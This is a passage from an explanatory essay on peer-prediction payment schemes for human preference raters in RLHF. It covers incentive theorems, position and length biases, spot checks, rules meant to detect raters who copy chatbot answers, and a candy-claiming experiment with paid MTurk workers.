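The third row narrowly violates the strong condition, because the best email doesn't beat the worst more reliably than it beats the second-best, but an honest rater still makes money. The last row is Chen and colleagues' own example of failure. It satisfies the weaker condition, since better emails usually win, yet an honest rater loses money and a rater who lies makes money.

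Chatbot responses could plausibly follow the pattern in the last row. Suppose each response adds one useful step to the one ranked below it and is slightly longer. Raters judge neighbours well because they notice the extra step and ignore the small difference in length. When they compare the best response with the worst, the difference in length is larger and may put some of them off the best one. In this three-response example, raters earn more by being honest if their accuracy on best against worst is above 50% by more than half the margin of their accuracy on neighbours. If they are right 90% of the time about neighbours, they must be right more than 70% of the time about best against worst.

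### Tests on sushi and music

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing data in which 249 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi. To limit differences in taste, they selected women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking and had mostly lived in the Kanto region or Shizuoka until age 15. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random, took the three comparisons from the rankings and calculated her payment. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

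Assuming the rankings were honest, the average payment was 0.137 on the scale from −2 to 2, and 76.3% of the women had a net gain. When the researchers replaced everyone's answers with random ones, only about half had a net gain. Replacing only one woman's answers also lowered her payments. The result didn't depend on the selection, since the average payment was 0.138 in the full set of 5,000 people, and 78.5% had a net gain. In the smaller groups they tried, that share ranged from 69.6% to 84.2%.

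These results are encouraging because the data did not fully meet the rule's assumptions. Among the 249 women, majority preferences were transitive for every set of three kinds of sushi, but they satisfied the strong condition for only 69% of those sets.

The researchers simulated honest answers and random clicking using rankings that people had given for another purpose, so nobody in this test earned money or chose a strategy. Random clicking is also not the most tempting alternative to honesty. A rater who knows which kinds of sushi are popular can predict other people's answers, and she will generally earn the most by reporting the popular order, even if she disagrees with it. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that no option is the favourite in advance.

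The data also suggest that women with unusual tastes earned less. If all 249 women had the same expected payment, luck over 100 draws would leave roughly one in six with a payment at or below zero. The actual share was nearly one in four.

The researchers tested an extension of the rule to social networks by simulating strategies on existing data from the music site Last.fm, as they had with the sushi data. Each of 1,892 users reported whether she listened to a particular artist, and the rule rewarded her for matching a friend's answer and penalised her for matching the answer of someone who wasn't a friend. For Lady Gaga, whom about 32% of users listened to, truthful answers earned 0.37 on average and gave 76% of users a net gain. Random answers with the same share of "yes" responses earned almost nothing. Truthful answers averaged 0.42 for both Britney Spears and Rihanna, but only 0.137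 for the Beatles, and the rule did worse for less popular artists. The test supports the general idea of uniform dominance, but it provides no evidence about preference labels because the users weren't comparing anything.

### How well chatbot responses fit the assumptions

The theorem assumes a common prior, which a workforce as international as NVIDIA's is unlikely to share exactly. However, the developer doesn't need to know what raters believe, and honesty requires only that Ana, if she prefers A to B, thinks C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) also suggests that some disagreement is tolerable. It uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, not to pay people, but it proves that honesty remains approximately optimal when participants' beliefs differ, provided that those beliefs come from the same distribution and the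 pool of participants is large enough.

A more demanding assumption is that all the responses look equally good before anyone reads them. Suppose everyone recognises A as the work of a newer model and expects it to be the best of the three 80% of the time, with the remaining rankings equally likely. If Ana reads carefully and prefers B, she loses about 8 cents on average by saying so, and would gain 8 cents by saying A. With the 70% and 90% accuracies used earlier, a rater who honestly disagrees with the favourite loses money on average once the favourite's chance of being best passes about 74%. The theorem also covers only strategies based on a rater's own judgment, so it leaves out coordination on length. Raters who all chose the longer response would earn 67 cents each.

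The rule also assumes that raters judge the same underlying quality. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for the quality of language model outputs but not for polarised questions. Suppose 65% of raters rank three condolence letters from warmest to most restrained, 35% rank them in reverse, and each group has the accuracies from the worked example. If Ana knows she is in the minority, she expects to lose about 10 cents by reporting honestly and gain 10 by reversing her answers.

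Raters most plausibly share a standard when they stand in for the developer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model and gives InstructGPT as an example, because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases. Even then, raters can make the same mistake. If a confident tone misleads most of them, the rule pays them for honestly reporting the wrong ranking.

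Finally, the bonus-penalty rule needs at least three responses to each prompt, and it compares reports from different people. Raters for the Anthropic and NVIDIA datasets saw two responses at a time. InstructGPT's raters saw more, but each ranked the whole set. A developer who already pays three people to judge the same pair could instead have each judge one of three related pairs. This would produce the same number of labels, but only one per pair, so the developer could no longer measure how often raters agree on the same question.

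### Newer proposals

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, address preference labels for RLHF directly. In their model, raters choose how much effort to make as well as whether to be truthful, whereas Chen and colleagues' raters care only about payment. They define three properties that a good payment scheme should have:

- uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, which concerns equilibria in which raters report without informing themselves
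- ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, a form of the requirement that honesty be an equilibrium
- effort competitiveness, which concerns raters' incentive to work

They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement and "hope to prove" that it can satisfy all three properties, so these are still goals. If the first property means eliminating uninformed equilibria altogether, Waggoner and Chen's theorem implies that it will be hard to achieve without trusted raters.

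*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) also addresses truthful preference data for language models. The closest successor to the bonus-penalty rule is *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which returns to plain matching. Each rater ranks several responses, earning a point for every pair she orders the same way as a peer and losing a point for every pair they order differently. If Ana ranks the emails A, B, C and Ben ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1.

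Plain matching fails when everyone expects the longer response to be better. The 2026 theorem excludes this case by assuming that the responses are interchangeable beforehand. It also assumes that a rater is more likely to form impressions that put two responses in the right order than the same impressions with those responses swapped. Under these conditions, a peer is more likely than not to share her view of each pair, whatever else she has noticed. Two honest raters with accuracies of 70% and 90% match on 66% of shared pairs. At $1 a point, that earns them 32 cents a pair, as much as the bonus-penalty rule pays with stakes twice as large. The drawback is that at least two people must judge each pair.

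Honest ranking is also stochastically dominant in this scheme. The proof starts from a dishonest ranking and swaps neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order, one pair at a time, until the ranking is honest. Each swap leaves the rater at least as likely to reach any given score.

However, the guarantee covers raters with finely graded impressions only because no response starts with an advantage. Even a slight, widely known advantage for one response could start a drift like the one in Frongillo and colleagues' essay example.

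Raters could also earn the maximum by all submitting the same fixed ranking, such as the order in which the responses appear. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each rater, so raters have no common labels to coordinate on. Honesty then pays more than any other strategy except all raters reversing their honest rankings. But rephrasing can change what raters are judging, especially when they are comparing tone, as they might with two condolence letters.

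The researchers tested the scheme in simulations with 25 raters and 30 items. In data generated to fit the model, honest rankings were more likely than random ones to reach any given score. With real sushi rankings, this held for most scores but not all. As the number of items grew, the scheme became more sensitive to the quality of a rater's ranking, relative to noise, than six alternatives, including the bonus-penalty rule. They acknowledge that it works less well when raters share what they call "cheap signals", such as when reviewers rank papers by the authors' institutions, which shuffling the papers doesn't hide.

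## Position, length and chatbot answers as shared cues

A developer can shuffle two responses so that each is equally likely to appear on the left. This stops raters from coordinating on position. But they can still coordinate on length, which shuffling doesn't change, or by pasting the pair into the same chatbot and copying its answer.

### What shuffling does to a dataset

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one and always shows the new model's response second. If raters slightly favor the response they read last, the new model wins some comparisons because of position. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately, without its position as an input. It can account for the extra wins only by giving higher scores to features that the new model's responses share, such as a chatty opening.

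The developer can model this bias by adding a position term, b, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a rater prefers the first response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(first) − r(second) + b)))

Raters lean towards the first response if b is positive and towards the second if it is negative. *DIAL* (2026), which corrects for position in AI models' judgments, cites a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver for this kind of extension.

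If the new model's response always comes second, the labels depend only on r(old) − r(new) + b, so no amount of data can distinguish a better model from a favoured position. Randomising the order makes it possible to estimate the two effects separately. Suppose the new model wins 70% of comparisons when its response comes second and 55% when it comes first. The log odds of winning, ln(P/(1 − P)), are 0.85 and 0.20. Their average, 0.52, is the gap between the models' scores, and half their difference, 0.32, is the size of the position effect. Without position bias, the new model would win 63% of the time.

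A developer who shuffles the order but leaves out b still treats both models fairly, because each gains from position as often as it loses. But position bias still adds noise, which shrinks the fitted gap between responses. Suppose one response scores 1 point higher than the other and raters have a strong position bias of 0.8. The better response wins 86% of the time in the favoured position and 55% in the other. It averages 70%, compared with 73% for unbiased raters, so the fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.87.

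### How strongly position sways people and models

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The rest averaged to a tie. Most of this 5.1-point gap came from slight preferences, where the second response led 18.5% to 14.8%. If position explained the whole gap, b would be about −0.13, and the second of two equally good responses would win 53% of the time.

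Position may not explain all of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Raters also scored each response for helpfulness before choosing between them, and they scored the second higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first higher in 33.9%. This similar gap is consistent with the second responses being better, but it doesn't rule out position bias, because raters had both responses when they scored them.

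Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, showed people 750 pairs of responses, each in both orders. They counted a judgment as biased if the rater chose the same position both times. The rate of biased judgments was 0.20 for the position with the higher rate, while random clicking produces about 0.25. An unbiased rater who picks the better response 72% of the time would also score 0.20, because she would sometimes err in one order but not the other. The result is therefore weak evidence of position bias in people.

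Language models acting as judges can have much larger position biases. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. The models chose the first-listed text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run, and in the median run, order decided 40% of the items. In the four sets of results that allowed the comparison, order decided 42% of items when a model judged its own text and 41% when it judged text from others. Position bias therefore added a lot of noise but did not favour the model's own writing.

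Other models show less position bias. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence in persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time when the order was random. The study also recorded people's choices, but the correct answer came second in most of the items they saw, so those choices can't isolate position bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people's choices in shuffled data split almost evenly between positions, while three model judges favored the second response, one of them choosing it more than 60% of the time. The even split is informative about people's position bias only if they saw the shuffled order, since shuffling the pairs after they chose would also produce it.

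Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether rearranging the list of possible scores improves model judgments. Six model judges scored one text at a time by choosing from the list. Its order changed which response ranked first for 15 to 41% of prompts. Averaging scores over ten balanced orders matched human scores better than repeating one fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the most biased judges. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, and judges that benefited got about two-thirds of the improvement from three orders. This is indirect evidence about preference labels because the researchers shuffled the possible scores, not the responses.

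*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) randomises the order of the responses each time a model judge ranks a set of five. A response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge.

### Shuffling between raters

Unlike a model, a person who judges the same pair repeatedly will remember their earlier answers, so a developer usually has to vary the order of the two responses between raters. How the developer does this also affects what raters can earn by coordinating.

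Suppose Ana and Ben earn $1 for a match and both always choose the response on the left. If they see the responses in the same order, they always match. If the developer randomizes the order separately for each of them, they have the same response on the left only half the time. Their match rate is then 50%, below the 68% that honest raters achieve with the wedding emails.

The developer must draw the order separately for each rater. Shuffling each pair once and showing everyone the same order protects the dataset from favouring one model, but raters who always choose the left still match every time. Giving Ben the reverse of Ana's order doesn't work either. They would never match if both always chose the left, but they would always match if one always chose the left and the other always chose the right.

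Always choosing the left is still an equilibrium after independent shuffling. If Ben does this, his reports are effectively coin tosses, so Ana earns 50 cents on average whatever she does and has no reason to start reading. However, both would now earn more if they were both honest.

### Choosing the longer response

Shuffling the order of the responses doesn't affect raters who always choose the longer one, because a response's length doesn't depend on its position. The following table shows average payments when all raters use the same strategy. The first three rows use the running example, in which the longer response is better in 80% of pairs and careful raters are right 70% of the time. The last row uses the example with three emails. All the payments are calculated from these invented examples, not taken from the papers that proposed the rules.

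| Payment rule | Honest | Left, in independent orders | Longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for a match | 58 cents | 50 cents | $1 |
| Chance-corrected, responses named A and B at random | 8 cents | 0 | 50 cents |
| Chance-corrected, reports coded "longer" or "shorter" | 5 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus-penalty | 32 cents | 0 | 67 cents |

In the second row, the developer labels the responses A and B at random in its files. Honest raters match on 58% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn 8 cents. Raters who choose the longer response match on 100% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn 50 cents.

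Random names also bring back the penalty for honest dissent. When Ana judges the shorter response better, Ben agrees with probability 0.447, while a report on an unrelated pair matches hers with probability 0.5. She loses 5.3 cents on average by reporting honestly and would gain 5.3 cents by saying that the longer response is better. Honesty isn't an equilibrium, because if Ben is honest, Ana earns 12 cents a pair by always choosing the longer response and 8 cents by reading.

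Under the bonus-penalty rule, Ana wins $2 when the third email's length falls between the lengths of the two she compares. This happens a third of the time, so she averages 67 cents. The rest of the time she gets nothing, but she never loses money, because ordering emails by length can't produce a cycle. Honest raters would also average 67 cents if they never made mistakes, but with the accuracies in the example they average 32 cents. The rule rewards raters for agreeing on a ranking, and raters who rank by length can agree perfectly.

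Neither the bonus-penalty theorem nor the proofs for the chance-corrected rules cover the strategy of choosing the longer response. In the models of both Chen and colleagues and Shnayder and colleagues, a rater can ignore her signal only by giving a fixed answer or tossing a private coin. A rater who chooses the longer response does neither, because she relies on a cue that every rater can see.

Two papers loosen or analyse these assumptions, but neither adds shared cues. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) lets a rater consider her signals from all tasks before reporting on any of them, but the signals are still her own. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) considers only raters who apply the same strategy separately to every task.

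Coding reports as "longer" or "shorter" removes the reward for coordinating on length, as the table's third row shows, but raters can coordinate on another feature, such as bullet points. If one response in every pair has bullet points, independently of length, raters who always choose it match on all shared pairs and half of the unrelated ones, and earn 50 cents again. The developer could separate the pairs in which the bulleted response is longer from the rest and compare reports only within each group, but each extra cue splits the data into smaller groups.

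It is unclear how many raters would settle on length without talking to one another. The 80% figure in the running example is deliberately high. In Koo and colleagues' test, people chose the longer response 52% of the time, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* reports 53.7% for its model judges. If honest raters who match 58% of the time choose the longer response in only 52% of pairs, Ana loses 6 cents a pair under plain matching by switching to length first. She can expect to gain only if she thinks Ben will switch too.

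A statement about majority opinion could help raters form such an expectation. Koo and colleagues added false statements of this kind to some comparisons, such as a claim that 85% of people preferred one response. People's choices matched the claim in 47% of evaluations, compared with a benchmark of 25% for random choice. That benchmark is too low for careful raters, because someone who ignored the claim and always preferred the same response in both orders would still match a randomly assigned claim about half the time.

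### When a free signal pays better than reading

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that shared cues are a problem for peer prediction in general. In their model, a rater can get a high-quality or a low-quality signal about each item. The developer wants the high-quality signal, which takes effort to get. The low-quality signal takes no effort, and in the simplest version every rater sees the same one, which is unrelated to the item's quality.

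The main example is students who grade each other's essays. A student can quickly count grammatical mistakes without following the argument. Similarly, raters comparing two AI responses could choose the one whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. This rule has nothing to do with quality, but raters who use it will agree almost every time, whatever order the responses appear in.

The theorems cover what Gao and colleagues call universal rules, which work for three or more raters without the developer knowing how their signals are distributed. Most rules proposed by 2016 are universal, including output agreement and the chance-corrected rules, but the original peer prediction rule is not.

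The proof relies on a universal rule calculating payments only from reports. Suppose raters who read only the first sentence of each response agree with one another in the same pattern as raters who read both responses in full. The rule must then pay both groups the same on average. Reading everything takes more effort, so every rater is better off if they all read only the first sentence. Gao and colleagues conclude that, for any universal rule that can elicit honest reports, there are situations in which every rater prefers a low-effort equilibrium to the honest one.

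A related theorem applies even if reading takes no effort. If two signals lead to different payments, the rule favours the one that pays more, and the developer can't guarantee that this is the signal the developer wants. Honesty can still be the best-paid equilibrium, but that depends on which cues raters happen to share.

These results show that no universal rule is safe in every situation, but not that raters in a particular labelling job will find a better-paid cue, or use it if they do. Shnayder and colleagues, whose rule is among those affected, acknowledge that coordinating on an unintended signal may pay more than honesty.

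### Spot checks with flat pay

In Gao and colleagues' alternative, a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, judges a random share of the items. Raters earn a reward for agreeing with the evaluator on those items and receive a fixed payment on the rest.

Suppose raters compare emails such as the two that turn down a wedding invitation. Careful raters are right 80% of the time, reading takes 9 cents' worth of effort, and an expert who is always right checks some of the pairs. On a checked pair, a rater earns $1 for matching the expert. Reading raises her chance of a match from 50% to 80%, so it is worth 30 cents on each checked pair. She will read if the probability of a check, p, satisfies

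0.30p > 0.09

The developer therefore needs to check more than 30% of pairs. Reading is then worthwhile for Ana whatever Ben does, because his reports don't affect her pay.

Now suppose the developer replaces the fixed payment on unchecked pairs with $1 for matching another rater. If everyone uses the alphabet, they match on every unchecked pair, compared with 68% if everyone is honest. Honest raters earn more than coordinating raters only if

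0.30p − 0.32(1 − p) − 0.09 > 0

This requires the developer to check more than 66% of pairs, over twice as many as with flat pay. It would have to check 74% to stop the coordination from being an equilibrium, because a lone rater who starts reading matches the others only half the time on unchecked pairs. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't change these thresholds if raters who choose alphabetically pick response A as often as response B.

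If a successful match on a checked pair pays $10, flat pay requires checks on 3% of pairs and matching pay requires 12%. These calculations use invented figures, but Gao and colleagues prove the general point. Their result applies when raters could do better by coordinating on the free signal even if reading took no effort and there were no checks. Under that condition, making honesty the best-paid equilibrium with peer prediction and spot checks takes at least as many checks as flat pay needs. Gao and colleagues show that the condition holds for all the universal rules they know of, given a suitable cue, though the rules that also ask raters for their beliefs require a further technical assumption about scoring.

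The comparison counts only the cost of checks, because Gao and colleagues assume that the developer doesn't care how much it pays raters. It also assumes that reading helps a rater match the expert more than the free cue does. The running example fails this condition under a simple check, because a rater who always chooses the longer response matches a perfect expert 80% of the time, while one who reads carefully matches only 70% of the time. Gao and colleagues' formula subtracts matches on unrelated items. With this formula, a rater who reads carefully earns 12.8 cents per checked pair and one who always reports "longer" earns nothing, provided the developer codes each report as "longer" or "shorter".

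Experts can also keep peer comparisons from turning into coordination on a cue. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Staff check the top layer, and students in each lower layer earn money or marks through peer prediction. The checks give the top layer a reason to be honest, which gives the next layer a reason too, and so on down. Students must know which layer they are in for the scheme to work.

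Both approaches need someone whose judgment the developer trusts, which is harder to find when two condolence letters differ only in warmth.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A chatbot's choices are a more convincing shared cue than length or alphabetical order because they depend on the content of the responses, so they can look like careful work. Raters also don't have to agree on a method in advance, as long as they ask similar chatbots which response is better.

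The evidence on how often raters use chatbots to choose their answers is indirect. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that as many as 40% of MTurk workers used language models to cheat when summarising text. Writing a summary takes much longer than choosing between two responses, so raters may have less to gain from using a chatbot for preference labels. The estimate is also three years old. NVIDIA's ban on language models in its HelpSteer3 collection shows that developers take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how many raters would otherwise use one.

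A developer pays human raters because it wants judgments that a chatbot can't supply. If raters copy a chatbot's answers, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences while the developer believes the model is learning human ones. The chatbot's labels may be more accurate than a tired rater's, but the developer can get those labels by asking the chatbot directly.

Even when reports are coded by length, raters who copy a chatbot can still earn more than honest raters. Suppose two raters copy a chatbot that picks the longer response in 70% of pairs and gives them both the same answer 90% of the time. They would match on unrelated pairs 58% of the time, so the chance-corrected rule would pay them 32 cents, compared with 5 cents for honest raters in the running example.

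If raters copy their answers from a chatbot with a position bias, shuffling the order of the responses can reduce their agreement. In the median run in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, order decided the model's choice on 40% of items. Two raters who showed such a model the same pairs in independently random orders would agree on the other 60% and about half of the 40%, or about 80% in total. They would agree more often if the model were less biased.

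### Paying for agreement beyond the chatbot's answer

Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that measures how much two raters agree beyond what a chatbot's answers can explain. The developer first asks a language model to label the pairs, then groups them by that label and applies the chance-corrected rule within each group. The unrelated pairs used for the penalty therefore always have the same label from the model.

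If Ana and Ben both copy answers identical to the developer's, they give the same report on every pair in a group. They then agree as often on unrelated pairs as on shared ones, so they score zero. Coding reports by length is a simpler version of this idea, in which the developer sorts pairs by word count instead of by a model's answer.

A chatbot may not give everyone the same answer. Suppose that for each pair of emails it picks the same one 95% of the time, and that this email is the better one in 80% of pairs. Suppose also that careful raters are right 80% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's. The next table shows the average payments at $1 a point, again calculated from invented figures.

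| Strategies | Chance-corrected rule | Rule that also accounts for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben both read | 18.0 cents | 12.8 cents |
| Ana copies, Ben reads | 16.2 cents | 3.1 cents |
| Both copy | 40.5 cents | 7.7 cents |

Two raters who copy earn more than twice as much as two who read under the ordinary rule, but less than them under the new rule. If Ben reads, Ana gains 9.7 cents by reading instead of copying, just enough to cover 9 cents' worth of effort. Copied answers still earn something because the developer's single answer doesn't perfectly reveal the chatbot's favourite.

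Zhang and colleagues' main theorem requires two conditions. Once the developer knows its own model's answer, a rater's chatbot answer must add almost no information about the right answer. Two raters' chatbot answers must also be almost unrelated once the developer knows the right answer and its own model's answer. If the developer also knows which reports count as agreeing, no strategy that combines reading with chatbot answers can beat honesty by more than a fixed error.

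With two possible answers, deviations of one percentage point from each condition allow that error to be as large as 0.28, which is more than the honest raters score in the example. The theorem applies only if honest raters' score exceeds the error, so it is of little use unless the developer's model accounts for nearly all the similarity between the raters' chatbots.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that some such condition is necessary. If the raters' chatbot answers remain related by an amount d, then in some cases raters gain at least 8d² (0.08 when d = 0.1) by combining their own judgment with the chatbot's. For example, they might report A only when both favour A, and B otherwise.

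A second result needs weaker conditions because it covers only simpler cheating. A rater using a "naive strategy" reports honestly on some pairs and, on the rest, copies a chatbot or clicks without using her own judgment. Honesty beats all such strategies if, after accounting for the developer's model, two careful raters' answers are more closely related than either two copied answers or a copied answer and a careful one. The example in the table satisfies this condition.

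A rater who reads both responses and asks a chatbot only when she is unsure could easily fall outside the naive category, because her own reading determines when she copies. The researchers, however, consider strategies more complex than naive ones impractical. Her behaviour is also harder to call cheating, and the researchers leave the distinction between harmful copying and useful assistance to future work.

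### Tests with simulated copying

Zhang and colleagues checked these conditions on two datasets. One had 3,459 social media comments, each labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic by five people. The other had 10,461 pairs of AI responses, each with preferences from two ordinary raters and two experts. The researchers asked five language models for labels, repeating each question three times.

The strong conditions usually failed. Even when the developer and the rater used the same model, its separate answers remained related. The weaker condition generally held when they used the same model but could fail when they used different ones. Before the correction, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to an expert's preferences than another expert's labels were. A chance-corrected rule would therefore have paid a rater more for copying GPT-4 than for judging like an expert.

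The researchers then replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters, who copied a model's answers, clicked at random or mostly gave the most common answer. Each type of cheater made up between 0 and 20% of raters. The next table shows how well three scoring methods separated real raters from cheaters when the copied answers came from GPT-4. A figure of 1 means every real rater scored above every cheater, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

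| Task | Plain matching | Chance-corrected | Accounting for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between responses | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The new rule made a large difference only for preferences. In the worst tenth of preference trials, the chance-corrected rule scored 0.43 or lower, so cheaters tended to outscore real raters. The equivalent figure for the new rule was 0.77. The new rule usually outperformed the chance-corrected rule even when a model labelled only half of the items. A developer who doesn't know which chatbot raters use can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest.

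These tests show that the rule can detect copying in data that resembles preference labels, but they didn't test whether it would discourage copying, because the cheaters were simulated and nobody's pay depended on the scores. The researchers also treated all the original labels as careful work, although some of the raters may have cheated. When cheaters are rare or use many different models, older statistical methods can do just as well, because the copied answers stand out from the majority.

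A low score doesn't prove copying either, because a careful rater whose honest views closely follow the developer's model also earns little. The rule gives no credit for agreement that the model explains. More accurate models would lower honest raters' pay further. If the model in the worked example picked the better email 95% of the time, two honest raters would earn 3.4 cents a pair instead of 12.8. Zhang and colleagues warn that once models clearly outperform people, the remaining agreement between human raters may reflect shared mistakes, which the rule would then reward.

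## How paid raters behaved in experiments

Other researchers have paid people under agreement rules and checked their reports against facts the researchers knew. The results conflict. In a game where players only had to say which candy they had received, most players on flat pay told the truth throughout, but most players whose pay depended on one another's claims did not. In counting and grading tasks that took some work, paying for agreement sometimes improved accuracy.

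### The candy game

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues report what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. They told MTurk workers in the United States a Halloween story in which some children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the candies at a type A house and 70% at a type B house, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one random candy. A clown then asks each child which kind she got and pays her based on her claim and the other children's.

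Each player's candy is a private signal, and her claim about it is a report. All players knew the proportions of the candies, so they shared a common prior, as the theory requires. Given those proportions, a player with M&M's should think there is a 59% chance that another player also has M&M's, and a player with gummy bears should think there is a 66% chance that another player also has gummy bears. Each player's best guess is therefore that any other player has the same candy she does.

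Players took an 11-page tutorial and had to pass a quiz. In the games with partners, they stayed with the same people for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' claims, but couldn't talk to them. Each player earned $1 plus her average reward per round. The experiment had 1,988 players, and the researchers analysed 824 games after dropping 37 in which someone lost connection.

In the first two treatments, three players took part and the researchers compared each claim with that of one randomly chosen partner.

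| Player's claim, partner's claim | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's, M&M's | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Gummy bears, gummy bears | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| M&M's, gummy bears | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears, M&M's | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| Average if everyone is truthful | $0.91 | $0.98 |

Treatment 2 is ordinary output agreement, which pays $1.50 for a match and 10 cents for a mismatch. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium in both treatments, but players earn more if they all give the same answer every time.

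Treatments 3 and 4 were attempts to remove that temptation. They had four players, and each player's reward depended on how many of the other three claimed M&M's.

| Others claiming M&M's | Treatment 3: "M&M's" | Treatment 3: "gummy bears" | Treatment 4: "M&M's" | Treatment 4: "gummy bears" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
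| 3 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.15 | $0.10 |

In Treatment 3, four players who all say "M&M's" earn 80 cents each, but any of them could get 90 cents by switching, so unanimity is not an equilibrium. Players can still profit while ignoring their candies if three always give one answer and the fourth always gives the other, but that is hard to arrange without talking. In Treatment 4, unanimity is an equilibrium but pays only 15 cents, compared with an average of 50 cents for answering truthfully.

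In Treatment 5, people played alone for 20 rounds and earned 90 cents a round whatever they claimed.

### Inferring strategies from claims

A player who receives gummy bears and says so may be honest, or may say "gummy bears" every time. To tell the two apart, the researchers used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which observations depend on an unseen state that can change from one step to the next. Here the unseen state is the player's strategy, defined by the probability that she claims M&M's after receiving M&M's and the probability that she claims them after receiving gummy bears.

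The researchers estimated the players' strategies from the data, and a set of four gave the best balance of fit and simplicity in each treatment. In Treatment 1, players using one of the four were close to perfectly honest, claiming M&M's 99% of the time after M&M's and 4% of the time after gummy bears. Players using another claimed M&M's at least 99% of the time whatever the candy. The researchers then used the model to estimate each player's most likely sequence of strategies, and counted a game as having reached an equilibrium when all its players' strategies fitted that equilibrium.

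The model treats players as independent, so it can't represent one player reacting to another. This probably matters little for the main results, because a simpler check of whether the claims themselves had settled into a pattern classified the games in almost the same way.

### What the players did

| Treatment | Main uninformative outcome by the end | Games ending in truth | Players truthful throughout |
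|---|---|---|---|
| 1: M&M's pay best | All claim M&M's: 46% of games | About 5% | About 15% |
| 2: plain matching | All claim gummy bears: 36% | Under 4% | – |
| 3: unanimity not an equilibrium | Random claims: 11% | None | 20% |
| 4: unanimity pays badly | All claim M&M's: under 2% | None | 16% |
| 5: flat pay, alone | – | – | Two thirds |

In Treatment 1, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to 46%. A third of players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to that claim partway through.

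Plain matching delayed this behaviour. In Treatment 2, 32% of players began by telling the truth, twice the share in Treatment 1. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of candies, and nearly all the honest players who changed strategy switched to "gummy bears". In an exit survey, some said they switched on purpose after noticing that others were more likely to receive gummy bears. The players knew about this small imbalance, and it was enough to coordinate them. Raters could coordinate on length in the same way, even if the longer response is better only slightly more than half the time.

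The incentives in Treatment 2 make the drift easy to understand. If her partners are honest, a player who always claims gummy bears averages 87 cents instead of 98. The bonus is an average over all rounds, so she loses 11 cents for the entire game. If her partners join in, each of them gains 52 cents.

The payment tables in Treatments 3 and 4 prevented most players from settling on one answer but didn't make them honest. More than half the players in Treatment 3 followed a strategy close to random, claiming M&M's 54% of the time when they got M&M's and 42% of the time when they got gummy bears. Gao and colleagues suggest that these players may have been exploring because they couldn't work out a good response to the complex table. In Treatment 4, 26% of players were always claiming M&M's by the end, perhaps because that column contained the $1.50 prize. Players in Treatment 4 averaged 57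 cents, slightly more than they would have earned if all had been truthful.

The contrast with flat pay is large, but the figures for whole games exaggerate it. Even if two thirds of people are honest, only about 20% of random groups of four will be made up entirely of honest people. Comparing individual players is fairer, and the gap is still wide, with 15 to 20% honest in the group games against two thirds on flat pay. The payment rule may not explain the whole gap, because players on flat pay had no partners and saw no one else's claims, and the researchers ran the treatments one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. A group on flat pay that saw its members' claims would have separated the effect of the payment rule from the effect of being in a group.

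### From candies to preference labels

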